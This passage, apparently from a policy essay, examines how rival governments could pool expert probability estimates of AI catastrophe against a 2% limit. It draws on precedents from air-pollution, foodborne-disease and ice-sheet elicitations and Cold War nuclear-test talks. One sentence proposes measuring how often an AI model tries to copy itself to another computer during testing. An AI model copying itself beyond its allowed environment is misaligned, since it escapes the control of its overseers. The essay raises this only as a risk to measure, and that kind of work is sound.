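If the starting point is 0.1%, both panels found evidence that raised their estimates. Combining that evidence gives a higher figure than either panel's own. Depending on the starting point, the same factor can therefore put the project far below the limit or at three times the limit.

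If the starting point is 1%, panel A is above it and panel B is below it. In cases like this, making the forecast less extreme is more often better. The method in *Extremizing and Antiextremizing* made forecasts less extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. Baron and colleagues also found later cases where the best factor was below 1, probably because the original forecasts were too extreme.

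Extremising also assumes that the experts have separate information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, show that the right amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, and that forecasts shouldn't be extremised at all if everyone has the same information. AI experts read many of the same papers, and after several Delphi rounds they have also read one another's reasons.

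In Lohn's example, two experts are 4.5% and 6% certain of a catastrophe, and each assigns 70% of her confidence to ignorance. If their evidence is independent, their combined certainty is 7.8%. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of the log-odds pool, which gives 5.2%. Experts from rival countries may have separate evidence if each government keeps its test results secret. In that case, it would be better for the governments to share the results, at least with the panels, than for the organisers to guess how much the results would have changed the estimate.

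Somebody also has to choose the factor, an objection raised in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*. When the organisers count eight experts from A and two from B, the log-odds pool is 3.2%, and a factor of only about 1.14 would lower it to 2%. For elections, an organiser can choose the factor that worked best on past forecasts. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so an international exercise should leave extremising out.

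### Weights by head, state, population or AI capacity

Organisers who don't weight experts by their performance on seed questions have to justify some other way of dividing the weight between countries. Suppose country A has 300 million people, country B has 1.2 billion, and A has three-quarters of the two countries' AI computing power. A's experts would get 20% of the weight if it were divided by population and 75% if it were divided by computing power.

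| Weights | Panel A's share | Linear pool | Log-odds pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By head (eight and two experts) | 80% | 4.1% | 3.2% | 5% |
| By state | 50% | 2.75% | 1.6% | 2.75% |
| By population | 20% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| By AI capacity | 75% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 5% |

Weighting every expert equally gives larger panels more influence, on the assumption that each expert is a separate source of evidence. But panel size often depends on who had the budget and contacts to recruit, and a government that noticed the advantage of a larger panel would have reason to send more people.

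Weighting by state follows the diplomatic principle that states are equal, which also gives each state one vote in the UN General Assembly. It protects a country with few experts from being outnumbered, and it is probably the only division of weight that two rivals would both accept. It works less well with more countries, because a government could change the result by inviting its allies. If a third state joins and its experts agree with panel B, the linear pool drops from 2.75% to 2%, and a fourth state like it would lower the figure to 1.6%.

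Weighting experts' estimates by their country's population is a poor way to estimate how large the risk is, because having more citizens doesn't make a country's experts know more about AI. The argument for doing so is that a catastrophe would harm people, so each person should count the same. That is a good argument about how much risk is acceptable, so population belongs, if anywhere, in the talks that set the 2% limit.

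One reason to weight countries' answers by AI capacity is that experts in the countries with the most advanced systems presumably know those systems best. Another is that a limit achieves little unless those countries obey it. However, this weighting gives the most influence to the governments that would lose the most from a strict limit. The countries would also have to agree on how to measure capacity, and counting chips would give a different result from counting leading models.

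Dietrich and List distinguish between choosing a formula because it is likely to be accurate and choosing it because it represents everyone fairly. Counting by head and weighting by capacity are attempts at accuracy, while weighting by state and by population are attempts at fairness. No evidence from AI forecasts shows which of the four is most accurate, so the choice should probably be based on fairness, which favours equal weights for a small group of states that agree on the membership in advance.

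### Leaving the panels apart

The organisers could also decline to combine the panels and publish each one's full distribution of answers. A pooled figure of 2.75% could mean that both panels said 2.75%, or that one said 5% and the other 0.5%. In the first case the governments agree about the danger and can discuss what to do, but in the second they first need to find out why their experts disagree. Pooling 5% and 0.5% by log-odds also gives 1.6%, a number no expert gave.

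Elkin and Pettigrew make a more formal case for keeping all the experts' probabilities as a set. This method passes all eight of their tests for pooling methods, while the linear and log-odds pools each fail several. For example, each panel can apply new evidence to its own estimate, so it doesn't matter whether the evidence arrives before or after the organisers put the set together.

The weakness of reporting a range is that one extreme expert can make it almost uninformative. If one of B's experts says 90%, the range runs from 0.5% to 90%. Publishing the distribution helps, because readers can see that four of B's five experts still say 0.5%. It also gives the outlier less influence than she would have in a linear pool.

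Negotiators will argue that a 2% limit requires a yes or no answer on whether the risk exceeds it. If the organisers publish only separate distributions, ministers and journalists will combine them anyway, and each can choose the formula that gives the answer they like. Governments can use a pooled figure without believing it. Dietrich and List describe a compromise in which people keep their own opinions and adopt the collective one only when they act for the group.

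Instead of pooling, though, the governments could agree beforehand on a rule for reading several figures.

| Rule | Verdict when the panels say 5% and 0.5% | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if either panel's median is above 2% | Stop | Either government can block the other's projects through its own panel |
| Stop only if both medians are above 2% | Go ahead | Either government can protect its own projects in the same way |
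| Stop if both are above, go ahead if both are below, and otherwise pause for more tests | Pause | Without a deadline, a disagreement could hold up a project indefinitely |

The last rule is the most sensible of the three, because it treats disagreement between the panels as a reason to learn more. It needs a date by which the panels must answer again and a default for when they still disagree. The linear pool with equal weight per panel would be a reasonable default. Its result stays the same however the question is split, and if one panel's figure stays above 4%, the other government cannot push the pooled figure below the limit by having its own experts say zero. The governments would have to set both the date and the default before any expert gave an estimate.

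## What elicitations across countries found in other fields

No published study compares an American panel with a Chinese one on AI catastrophe, but researchers in other fields have put the same questions to experts from several countries. The clearest comparison is on air pollution, where an American and a European panel estimated the same quantity within a few years of each other and gave much the same answers. Studies of foodborne disease, melting ice sheets and nuclear accidents are less informative about national differences, because the organisers mixed nationalities or asked experts about different regions.

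### Two panels on air pollution

Fine particles are specks of soot, dust and chemicals less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to estimate how many deaths a cleaner-air rule would prevent, because prevented deaths make up 85% to 95% of the dollar benefits it has reported for such rules. In 2002 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, told the EPA to better describe the uncertainty in these estimates and to formally ask experts for their judgments where the data were limited or conflicting.

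The EPA hired the consulting firm Industrial Economics, whose *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2006) describes the result. Other scientists nominated the panel of eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one physician. Interviewers questioned each expert for about eight hours, first about biological mechanisms and possible errors in the main studies, then about how much annual adult deaths in the United States would fall if the average level of fine particles fell by one microgram per cubic metre. Each expert gave five quantiles, saw them drawn as a curve, and adjusted them until the curve matched their earlier answers.

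The experts later met to discuss one another's answers, which the organisers showed without names. The organisers did not seek a consensus. Four experts privately made changes afterwards, but only one changed his quantiles.

*Uncertainty in mortality response to airborne fine particulate matter* (Tuomisto, Wilson and colleagues, 2008) describes how the organisers also scored the six members of the European panel on 12 seed questions. The Europeans estimated the effect of cleaner air in the United States, as the Americans had, and separately in the European Union.

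The table gives the range of the experts' median estimates. It includes a pilot study that the EPA commissioned before the main American panel.

| Panel | Experts | Fall in deaths per microgram |
|---|---|---|
| American pilot, 2003–04 | 5 | Near 0 to 0.7% |
| American, 2006 | 12 | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| European | 6 | 0.6% to 1.3% |

About 2.4 million people died in the United States each year at the time, so the American range corresponds to roughly 17,000 to 38,000 deaths prevented per year. *Concentration Response Functions for Ultrafine Particles and All-Cause Mortality and Hospital Admissions* (Hoek, Boogaard and colleagues, 2010) gives a somewhat wider range for the American panel, 0.6% to 2%, and the same European range as in the table.

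The panels differed much less from each other than their members did. In each panel, the highest median was more than twice the lowest, but the two panels' ranges almost coincide. The American range in the table is 0.9 percentage points wide and the European one 0.7, a ratio of 1.29. A larger panel usually has a wider range, and if 12 people and 6 people are drawn at random from the same bell curve, the range of the 12 will on average be about 1.29 times as wide.

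Small panels could also have detected a fairly small difference here. Ranges of that width imply a standard deviation of about 0.28 percentage points, so with panels of 12 and 6, chance alone would rarely produce a difference in averages of more than 0.27 points, about a quarter of the effect. By the same convention, the odds given by two panels of 10 on AI catastrophe would need to differ almost sixfold to be detectable.

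However, one member of the "American" panel worked at the University of Ottawa, and another had left the University of Southern California for Barcelona by the time the report came out.

The two American panels differed more than the American and European ones did. The pilot's highest median was about the same as the main panel's lowest. Industrial Economics attributes most of the change to research published between the two studies, and some of it possibly to the choice of experts. Its report on the pilot, *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship* (2004), covers only five people, so one or two unusual choices of expert could have had a large effect. An organiser who had compared the pilot with the European panel might have mistaken the effects of timing and expert selection for a transatlantic disagreement.

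### Doubts about cause, and a later check

The 12 Americans also estimated the probability that fine particles cause early deaths at all. Ten said 90% or more, one said 70% and one said 35%. Each expert could include this doubt in his estimate of the effect or state it separately. The two who gave the lowest probabilities stated it separately, so the table shows how large they thought the effect would be if it existed. If the doubt were included, the median for the expert who said 35% would be zero, because he thought the link probably wasn't causal.

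This makes it easy to overstate how much the experts agreed. Colonna, Koutrakis and colleagues (2022) write in *Mortality Attributable to Long-Term Exposure to Ambient Fine Particulate Matter* that no expert on either panel put the probability of no effect at 5% or more. That can only be true of the estimates that assume a causal link, since two of the Americans put the probability of no causal link at 30% and 65%.

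Later research allows a rough check on both panels. By 2022 many more studies had followed large groups of people for years, and Colonna and colleagues put the effect in the United States at about 0.8% per microgram and considered the case for a causal link overwhelming. That figure is inside both panels' ranges but near the bottom of each, and estimates from individual studies still range from −1.4% to 2.6%.

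If 0.8% is right, most of the experts on both sides of the Atlantic probably gave estimates that were too high. Many of the Americans had raised the published figure from the largest study because they suspected it was biased downwards. Comparing panels from two countries can't reveal this kind of error, because experts who read the same studies and share the same suspicions will make the same one. Most of the Americans had worked on the main American studies themselves.

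### What the weights and the governments did

Tuomisto and colleagues found significant differences in how well the six European experts judged their own uncertainty. Equal weighting gave an acceptable result on the seed questions, and weighting by performance gave a better one. The gap between the continents was too small to need correcting. The effect of performance weights on it cannot be determined, because the American study published no combined estimate.

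For the American panel, the organisers instead tested how much each expert affected the pooled result. In a simplified calculation of benefits, no expert moved it by more than 8% in either direction. With 12 equally weighted experts whose medians differ by a factor of two, one person can't easily change the result much.

The EPA commissioned the American panel solely for use in its own analyses. Roman, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*, report that the experts' answers pointed to possibly larger effects and wider uncertainty than the EPA was then using. The EPA's *Summary of Expert Opinions on the Existence of a Threshold* (2010) later included the panel among the evidence on whether there is a safe level of fine particles. The European panel's organisers were instead studying deaths caused by smoke from the oil wells that burned in Kuwait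 in 1991. TU Delft's *Health impact of the 1991 Kuwait oil fires* now uses that panel's data to teach students the Classical Model.

### When the evidence is thinner

Ultrafine particles are smaller still. When Hoek's team met 11 European experts in Utrecht in August 2008, nobody had studied the effects of long-term exposure to them. The experts had five studies of deaths, all covering short-term exposure. They estimated how far deaths would fall if the air contained 1,000 fewer ultrafine particles per cubic centimetre, which the organisers chose as roughly comparable to one microgram of fine particles.

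The experts all came from one continent, but their medians ranged from 0.1% to 1.2%. Epidemiologists, toxicologists and clinicians did not differ strikingly. Much of the variation came from how each expert dealt with the missing studies. Five kept to the short-term results, and their estimates averaged 0.29%. The other six tried to estimate the long-term effect, and their estimates averaged 0.56%. Three of those six multiplied the result of the same short-term study by six, the ratio of long-term to short-term effects for fine particles, and their estimates were the three highest on the panel.

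Comparing two countries on a question like this requires knowing which shortcut each expert took. If most Europeans had multiplied by six and most Americans had not, their panels would have differed greatly, but nationality would have mattered only through the habits of research groups. An organiser can find this out only by asking experts to write down their reasons, as Hoek and colleagues did.

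The wider spread also makes a real difference between panels harder to detect. If a second panel of 11, from another continent, gave answers as scattered as these, its typical estimate would have to be almost twice the Europeans', or about half, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The organisers restricted the panel to people based in Europe for budgetary reasons, though they asked scientists outside Europe to nominate members. They contacted 126 potential nominators, and 43 replied.

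### Foodborne disease

The World Health Organization (WHO) ran a much larger exercise in 2013 and 2014 to estimate what share of certain illnesses comes from food rather than water, animals, soil or other people. Few countries have the data, so the organisers asked experts about 19 hazards, including cholera, *Salmonella* and lead, in each of 14 regions.

Hald, Aspinall and colleagues (2016) recruited experts for *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* by starting from international networks and asking each contact to suggest others. They did not select on publications alone, because that would have excluded field workers and food-safety staff in developing countries. Of 299 people approached, 154 said they were interested, 100 enrolled and 72 gave usable answers. Nobody was paid, and most of those who dropped out said they had no time.

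The organisers cared about where experts had worked rather than their nationality. For some hazards, every expert on the panel estimated the share for all 14 subregions. For others, mainly the bacteria and viruses that cause diarrhoea, experts chose the subregions they knew, so the set of experts varied by subregion.

The regional figures differ a lot. For one type of *E. coli* that causes diarrhoea, the panels attributed 72% of cases in the part of the Americas with the lowest death rates to food. In Africa, they attributed 29% to food and nearly half to water. The ranges around the two food figures are wide and overlap, at 20% to 97% for that part of the Americas and about 2% to 62% for Africa.

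These differences probably come mostly from the places rather than the experts. Where water is clean, food accounts for a larger share of the remaining cases. The estimates for brucellosis, a livestock disease that people also catch, support this reading because a single panel covered every region and its figures still differed. It attributed 75% of cases to food in the same part of the Americas and 44% in Africa. Where separate groups covered separate regions, however, nobody can tell how much of a gap comes from the experts. To find out, the organisers would have had to ask the African specialists about the Americas and the American specialists about Africa, much as the European air-pollution panel estimated deaths in the United States.

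### Weights on a worldwide panel

The experts did poorly on the seed questions. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, report that only 4 of the 72 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical accuracy. In comparable studies, 29% of experts passed. The team attributes the low scores to how the study had to be run. The experts were spread around the world and had never taken part in an elicitation. Newly trained interviewers questioned them remotely in five languages, and the organisers had no budget for the face-to-face meetings they would have preferred.

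An exercise on AI between two or three countries could avoid most of these problems, but not the cost of avoiding them.

A simple average of the experts' distributions was still acceptably calibrated because their errors partly offset one another, but it was vague. Its average information score was 0.52, and performance weighting more than doubled that to 1.14 with only a small loss of calibration.

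Hald and colleagues say performance weighting beat equal weighting in 62% of 112 panels, which differed in their members or seed questions. Aspinall and colleagues say 69%, without explaining the difference. Both figures are unimpressive because the team tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, a test that performance weighting nearly always wins. The panels also shared too many members to count as 112 separate trials.

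The best weighting also selected the same few experts in many panels, so a handful of people determined the figures for several regions. This matters for a body whose members expect to be heard. The WHO study doesn't treat it as a political problem, and it may not have been one for estimates of the share of *Salmonella* that comes from food.

Experts who gave narrow ranges also tended to be badly calibrated. The rank correlation between narrowness and calibration was −0.40, mostly because of the least accurate experts. Giving extra weight to whichever national group seemed most confident would therefore probably make the estimate worse.

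Governments and international bodies used the results. The WHO used them in its first worldwide estimates of foodborne disease. It used expert elicitation again when it updated those estimates, with a 26-member advisory group and about 200 other scientists, according to *WHO estimates of the global, regional, and national burden*. In *Attribution of country level foodborne disease to food group and food types*, Sapp, Amaya and colleagues (2022) applied the method to Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Rwanda to support projects on the safety of beef, dairy, poultry and vegetables.

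### Mixed panels on ice sheets and nuclear accidents

The 2019 ice-sheet study, led by the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber, held one workshop in the United States and another in Britain. Experts estimated how much each physical process in Greenland and the two halves of Antarctica would add to sea levels. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reprints a question about how many millimetres Greenland's snowfall, melting and loss of icebergs would each contribute by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C.

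Adding up the three ice sheets' contributions to sea-level rise requires an assumption about whether they rise and fall together. Suppose each contribution has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres. The standard deviation of the total is then about 35 centimetres if the three are independent and 60 centimetres if they always move together. The worst plausible total is much higher in the second case, even though each expert's answers for the individual sheets are the same.

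For 5°C of warming, the combined estimate was a median of 51 centimetres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178. For 2°C, the median was 26 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 81. These estimates pooled both workshops as a single panel, so they don't show American and British views separately. Cooke and colleagues found that the performance weights varied widely with the choice of seed questions, so a slightly different list could have let one person from one workshop determine the estimate.

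Scientists have argued publicly about how to calculate results from experts' answers, not about the experts' nationalities. When two Dutch researchers questioned an earlier ice-sheet elicitation, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* with a further analysis of the critics' own way of combining the answers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change later drew on the 2019 study for the upper end of its sea-level projections, to which it attached low confidence.

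In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission faced a harder version of the same problem, because each had its own computer model for predicting the harm from a reactor accident, and the models needed different inputs. An expert who worked with one could not sensibly estimate the parameters of the other. So the organisers asked mixed panels of Americans and Europeans about quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as how much radioactive material would be in the air at a certain distance downwind. Analysts could then work back from the answers to the inputs for either model.

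This let the two agencies share one set of expert answers without first agreeing whose model was right. Because the exercise was built to produce joint distributions, it can't show whether Americans and Europeans disagreed. Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens wrote a guide to the procedure for the European Commission's nuclear safety programme. Aspinall and colleagues later measured their own WHO study against that guide and found that it fell short.

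Two panels that make different assumptions about how AI might cause harm could borrow the idea. The organisers could ask each panel how often a given AI model will try to copy itself to another computer in a specified test, instead of asking for the probability of "loss of control". Each panel could then use the answer in its own reasoning. This would work only for the early steps towards a catastrophe, because nobody can measure the later ones.

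### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All these fields had measurements of quantities closely related to the question. Tuomisto and colleagues could ask for values that became known between the interviews and the analysis, and the WHO could ask about blood lead levels or child deaths. Following more people for longer could correct even a bad forecast about fine particles, as happened within 15 years.

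Ten of the 12 American experts were nearly sure that particles kill people, and they disagreed mainly about how many. AI experts disagree more about whether a catastrophe would happen at all, so most of them are in the position of the one panelist who gave a 35% chance that the link was causal. Experts can agree much more easily on the size of an effect they all accept, and such agreement is weak evidence that experts in two countries would agree that a danger exists.

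The participants were also mostly allies. The WHO recruited worldwide and translated its questions into Russian and Chinese, but it asked about stomach infections and lead. A ministry may dislike being told that its country's food makes people ill, but it has no reason to fear that the estimate will hold back its army or its leading companies. A high estimate for fine particles gave neither the United States nor the European Union an advantage over the other, and each could use the answer for its own rules. A high estimate for AI would be an argument for slowing AI development, and each government would prefer that another country slow down.

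The air-pollution experts also had a shared body of published research. Much of the comparable evidence on AI consists of safety tests that companies and governments keep private. American and Chinese panelists may each have seen results that the other group has not. The two panels could therefore give different answers without either being biased or careless, and the organisers would mistake this for a national difference unless they had recorded what each expert had been allowed to read.

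## Expert assessments that rival governments made together

Governments that distrust each other have sometimes had their experts make a technical judgment together. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked on how to detect secret nuclear tests. American and Russian specialists later assessed nuclear terrorism and Iran's missiles, and nearly every government takes part in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In each case the members negotiated a common text. Unlike in the scored elicitations among mostly allied countries, nobody tested them on seed questions or combined their separate probabilities by a formula. The cases are therefore good evidence about what rival governments will accept but poor evidence about accuracy.

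| Exercise | Who chose the experts | Whom they acted for | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Governments | Governments, though the Americans had few instructions | One recommended detection network, with percentages for what it could detect |
| Group of Scientific Experts, 1976–96 | Governments | Governments | Unanimous reports on a monitoring network |
| Iran's missiles, 2009 | Private organisers | Themselves | Consensus report, with estimates in years |
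| Nuclear terrorism, 2011 | Two research institutes | Themselves | Joint report, in words |
| IPCC, since 1988 | Governments and other bodies nominate, a bureau of scientists selects | Themselves, but governments approve the summary | Findings in words tied to ranges of probability |

### The 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests

In March 1958 the Soviet Union finished a large series of nuclear tests and announced that it would stop testing. The United States was about to start a series of its own and needed a reply. According to Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles repeated an old American offer of technical talks on how to police a test ban. He thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to accept, but it did so in May, and the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July.

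Each side brought scientists from four countries. The Western panel had three Americans, two Britons, a Frenchman and a Canadian. The American government tried to balance its delegates' opinions about a test ban. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to include Edward Teller, a physicist who doubted that a ban was wise, but met so much resistance that he proposed Ernest Lawrence instead. The government also left out the strongest supporters of a ban. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had a reputation for neutrality, led the delegation.

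Dulles told the Americans to treat the conference as purely technical and said he expected them to need no political guidance. The Soviet panel included Semen Tsarapkin, one of the country's leading diplomats. He never spoke in the formal sessions, but the other participants could see that he was crucial in deciding the Eastern position. The Americans brought only junior diplomats, as advisers.

The American scientists most needed guidance on how large an explosion could go undetected without endangering their country. No affordable network could detect every test, so somebody had to decide how much risk to accept. Their government never did, and the scientists had to make this political choice themselves while negotiating the number of detection posts.

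They had little evidence to work with. Underground explosions were the hardest to detect, because they shake the ground much as small earthquakes do. Seismologists told the two apart by the first movement that their instruments recorded. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake usually pulls it inwards in some. But the United States had set off only one bomb deep underground, a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier in 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.)

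The two sides considered three networks.

| Network | Posts | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet proposal | 100 to 110 | By Western estimates, identify 5% of 1-kiloton underground explosions, 50% of 5-kiloton ones and 90% of 20-kiloton ones |
| First Western design | About 650 | Identify 90% of 1-kiloton underground explosions |
| Agreed network | 160 to 170 on land, about 10 ships | Recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but few of those as strong as a 1-kiloton one |

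Fisk suggested a report that listed all three networks with their strengths and weaknesses. Yevgeni Fedorov, who led the Soviet scientists, would accept only a report that listed one network. Fisk tried to find out whether Washington considered the compromise an acceptable risk, but got no answer, and the experts recommended it anyway. A report with three options would have made it clear that governments still had to choose how much risk to take.

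Evidence could still influence the bargaining. Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, gives an example in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. When the Soviet scientists overestimated how far away instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on data from more than 200 observations. Their estimates were much lower, and the Soviet side accepted them with minor changes.

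Disagreements with political stakes took longer to settle. The West wanted aircraft to collect radioactive dust, and the Soviet delegation, which feared spying, resisted for weeks before agreeing that a country's own aircraft could make such flights with foreign observers on board. This was the only wording the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

When the two sides could not agree, they usually settled on vague wording or left the matter out. One meeting on how to detect explosions at very high altitudes ran from ten in the morning until after eight in the evening, although neither side had data to present. In the end they recommended no method. Fedorov was almost disappointed when the West gave way, because his team had spent Sunday writing papers to refute its position.

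The experts estimated, in percentages, how well the network would perform, but they gave no error range for those figures and no probability that any country would cheat. Each side also kept secret how well its own national network worked, so the experts could not pool everything they knew.

### How new data undid the agreement

The experts agreed on their report on 21 August. The next day President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban based on it and to stop American tests for a year once the talks began. He considered the conclusions especially important because the Soviet experts had agreed to them. The talks opened on 31 October.

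By then the United States had set off eight more bombs underground in Nevada, two of which gave useful data. American seismologists now put Rainier's magnitude at 4.06 instead of 4.25. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so an explosion of a given size resembled many more earthquakes than previously thought. The seismologists also decided that the first movement had to be three times as strong as the background noise, not twice, before anyone could rely on its direction.

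The American delegation presented these findings in January 1959. The experts had estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would be impossible to tell from explosions of about five kilotons. The new estimate was at least ten times as high, or 200 to 1,000 a year. If inspectors could visit 20 suspicious sites a year, chosen at random, the chance that they would visit the site of a single secret test would be one in three with 60 unidentified events and one in 30 with 600.

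The estimate of Rainier's magnitude changed by only 0.19, less than half the 0.4 margin of error that seismologists attached to such measurements. The scientists who first described the findings to the American and British negotiators considered them within experimental error. But the 1958 report's range of 20 to 100 earthquakes, based on a single underground test, was so narrow that the new estimate fell entirely outside it. The Soviet delegation treated the report as the agreed scientific basis for a treaty and would not accept any revision.

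In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, Fisk tells American officials that the new data were much more reliable than those from the Rainier test alone, but that further tests could raise or lower the estimate. The Soviet Union refused to discuss the data until November 1959. It then agreed to a second group of experts, who ended up in a dispute along national lines. Jacobson and Stein infer that the Soviet scientists had orders not to accept anything that made detection look harder than it had in 1958.

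The 1958 conference had also paid little attention to cheating. Hans Bethe, an American physicist, had presented a paper arguing that nobody could greatly muffle the seismic waves of an underground explosion. Within months, other American scientists had a theory of how to do it. Most Western members of the second group thought muffling was a more serious problem for the agreed network than the new earthquake figures, because they could see no effective remedy for it.

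Later research made detection look easier again. American scientists had assumed that the Soviet Union had about 600 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4, based on records from 1932 and 1936. By 1962 they had lowered that estimate to 170. They also found that instruments in deep holes were five to ten times as sensitive as those on the surface. By the late 1960s, detection was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, though nobody had built the network designed in Geneva.

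The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each country could detect well enough from outside the others' territory. The governments reached agreement by leaving underground tests out of the ban, since their experts had disagreed about them, and the treaty required no inspections. During the negotiations in Moscow, Frank Press, the seismologist on the American team, tried to meet Soviet seismologists, but his hosts said that all of them were out of town or busy.

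The conference was still useful to both sides. Before it, many members of the American delegation suspected the Soviet Union of planning to test in secret while a ban held back the West. Scoville reports that all the Western representatives he asked had changed their minds, partly because the Soviet scientists pushed for a network that could detect very small explosions. He predicted that the Soviet Union would sooner break a ban openly than risk being caught cheating, and when it resumed testing in 1961, it did so openly.

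### Twenty years of seismologists

The next attempt gave the experts a narrower task and much more time. Sweden proposed a group of experts on how countries could cooperate to monitor a complete test ban, according to the 1976 minutes of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. Sweden belonged to neither Cold War alliance, and many other delegations supported its proposal, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. The forum set up the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

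Governments appointed the members, according to the Norwegian seismic observatory NORSAR, and most were seismologists. Their job was to work out what an international monitoring system should look like. They didn't have to decide whether a particular country was likely to cheat, or how many inspections it should accept.

The group wrote its reports by consensus. Basham (1977), a Canadian member, told his government that by the fourth meeting the members had agreed on first drafts of all the remaining chapters of the final report. In 1984, when relations between the superpowers were very bad, the chairman, Ola Dahlman, sent the group's third report to the Conference on Disarmament (1984) with a letter noting that the members had adopted it unanimously. Requiring unanimity makes a report hard for any government to disown, but it also gives each government's appointee a veto and hides from outsiders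 any findings that some members doubted.

The 1958 conference ended after seven weeks, but the group could revise its work as instruments improved. By August 1991 it had held 32 formal sessions, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). It also ran trials of the system. Its last report, in August 1996, covered the third trial's implications for the seismic part of a test ban treaty's monitoring network.

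Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the following month, with a worldwide monitoring network. The experts could not have brought this about alone, since the Cold War had to end first, but governments had a tested design when they wanted one. The treaty has still not entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not, but the network is running and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

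### Iran's missiles

In the late 2000s, the United States planned to put missile interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to defend against Iran. Russia objected, and one question in the dispute was how soon Iran could build missiles able to reach Europe. In 2007, the EastWest Institute (EWI), a private organisation that works on international conflicts, brought senior Americans and Russians together. According to CISAC's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential*, they decided to attempt a joint study. Most outside experts thought this was impossible, according to *EWI's 2009 U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Iran*.

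Six experts from each country published a consensus report in May 2009. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran nuclear danger downplayed in reports*, they concluded that Iran would need one to three years to make a nuclear device once it chose to. They said it was unclear whether Iran had made that choice. They thought Iran would need six to eight years to develop a missile able to carry a 1,000-kilogram warhead 2,000 kilometres.

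These estimates are useful, but they don't show how confident the experts were. The American and Russian experts might also have given different ranges if asked separately. A structured elicitation would have recorded their confidence and any such differences.

The experts also gave policy advice, writing that the proposed defences would not be dependable against Iranian missiles and that it made no sense to go ahead with them. This was close to the Russian government's position. Via Satellite (2009) noted that Pentagon officials had already rejected the claim that the interceptors wouldn't work. Theodore Postol of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who represented the American team at a briefing for members of the UN Security Council, was a well-known critic of American missile defence. Having equal numbers of experts from each country doesn't guarantee a balance of opinion on the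 disputed question. The American government had at least tried to achieve that balance in 1958.

The organisers had good access to both governments. According to Fox News (2015), they presented the main conclusions in February 2009 to the American national security adviser, James Jones, and to two senior Russian officials, Sergey Lavrov and Nikolai Patrushev. Jones had been one of the study's leading supporters before he took office (EastWest Institute, *Iran missile threat not seen in six years*).

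That summer, Presidents Obama and Medvedev agreed that their governments would assess missile threats together. An American diplomatic cable published by Scoop describes the second round of these talks, in December 2009. The Russian officials came "prepared to engage seriously" and presented their own evaluations of Iranian and North Korean missiles. The private study probably helped make such talks seem possible, though nobody has shown that it caused them. Obama also cancelled the Polish and Czech plan in September 2009, but his administration cited American intelligence about Iran and replaced the plan with a different system.

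### Nuclear terrorism

The 2011 assessment dealt with nuclear terrorism, which threatened both countries. Harvard's Belfer Center and the Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies in Moscow worked on it for nearly a year, according to the Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism*. The lead American author, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, was a former intelligence official, and the Russian authors included a retired colonel general and a retired colonel. Former members of the CIA, the Russian security service and both countries' military intelligence agencies also took part. People like these know how officials in their governments think and can speak more freely than serving officials.

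The authors did not estimate how likely a nuclear terrorist attack was. They argued that the consequences would be so terrible that even a small probability justified urgent action. They did not need a number because the steps they recommended, such as better protection of nuclear facilities and more police cooperation against smuggling, would help both countries whether the probability was 1% or 0.01%. A rule that stopped projects above a 2% risk would need an estimate to determine which projects to stop.

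Russia and the United States agreed about the threat but not about the response. In 2011 former military, police and diplomatic officials from both countries acted out a nuclear terrorism crisis in Moscow, and the exercise revealed significant differences between the two sides. Defense One's *New Report Says Russia, U.S. Must Do More to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* (2013) describes a follow-up report that drew on this exercise. Two years after the assessment, its organisers were still urging both governments to do more to prevent nuclear terrorism.

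### The climate panel

The IPCC is the largest and longest-running of these bodies. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, elected by the member governments, then chooses among the nominees for expertise and a mix of regions. The authors write as scientists, not as representatives of their countries. Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors must respond.

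Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, and it passes only if they reach consensus. The scientists are in the room and can object to any change that doesn't match the underlying chapters. Governments accept those chapters as a whole, so they have a say in how the findings are presented but don't edit the full evidence behind them.

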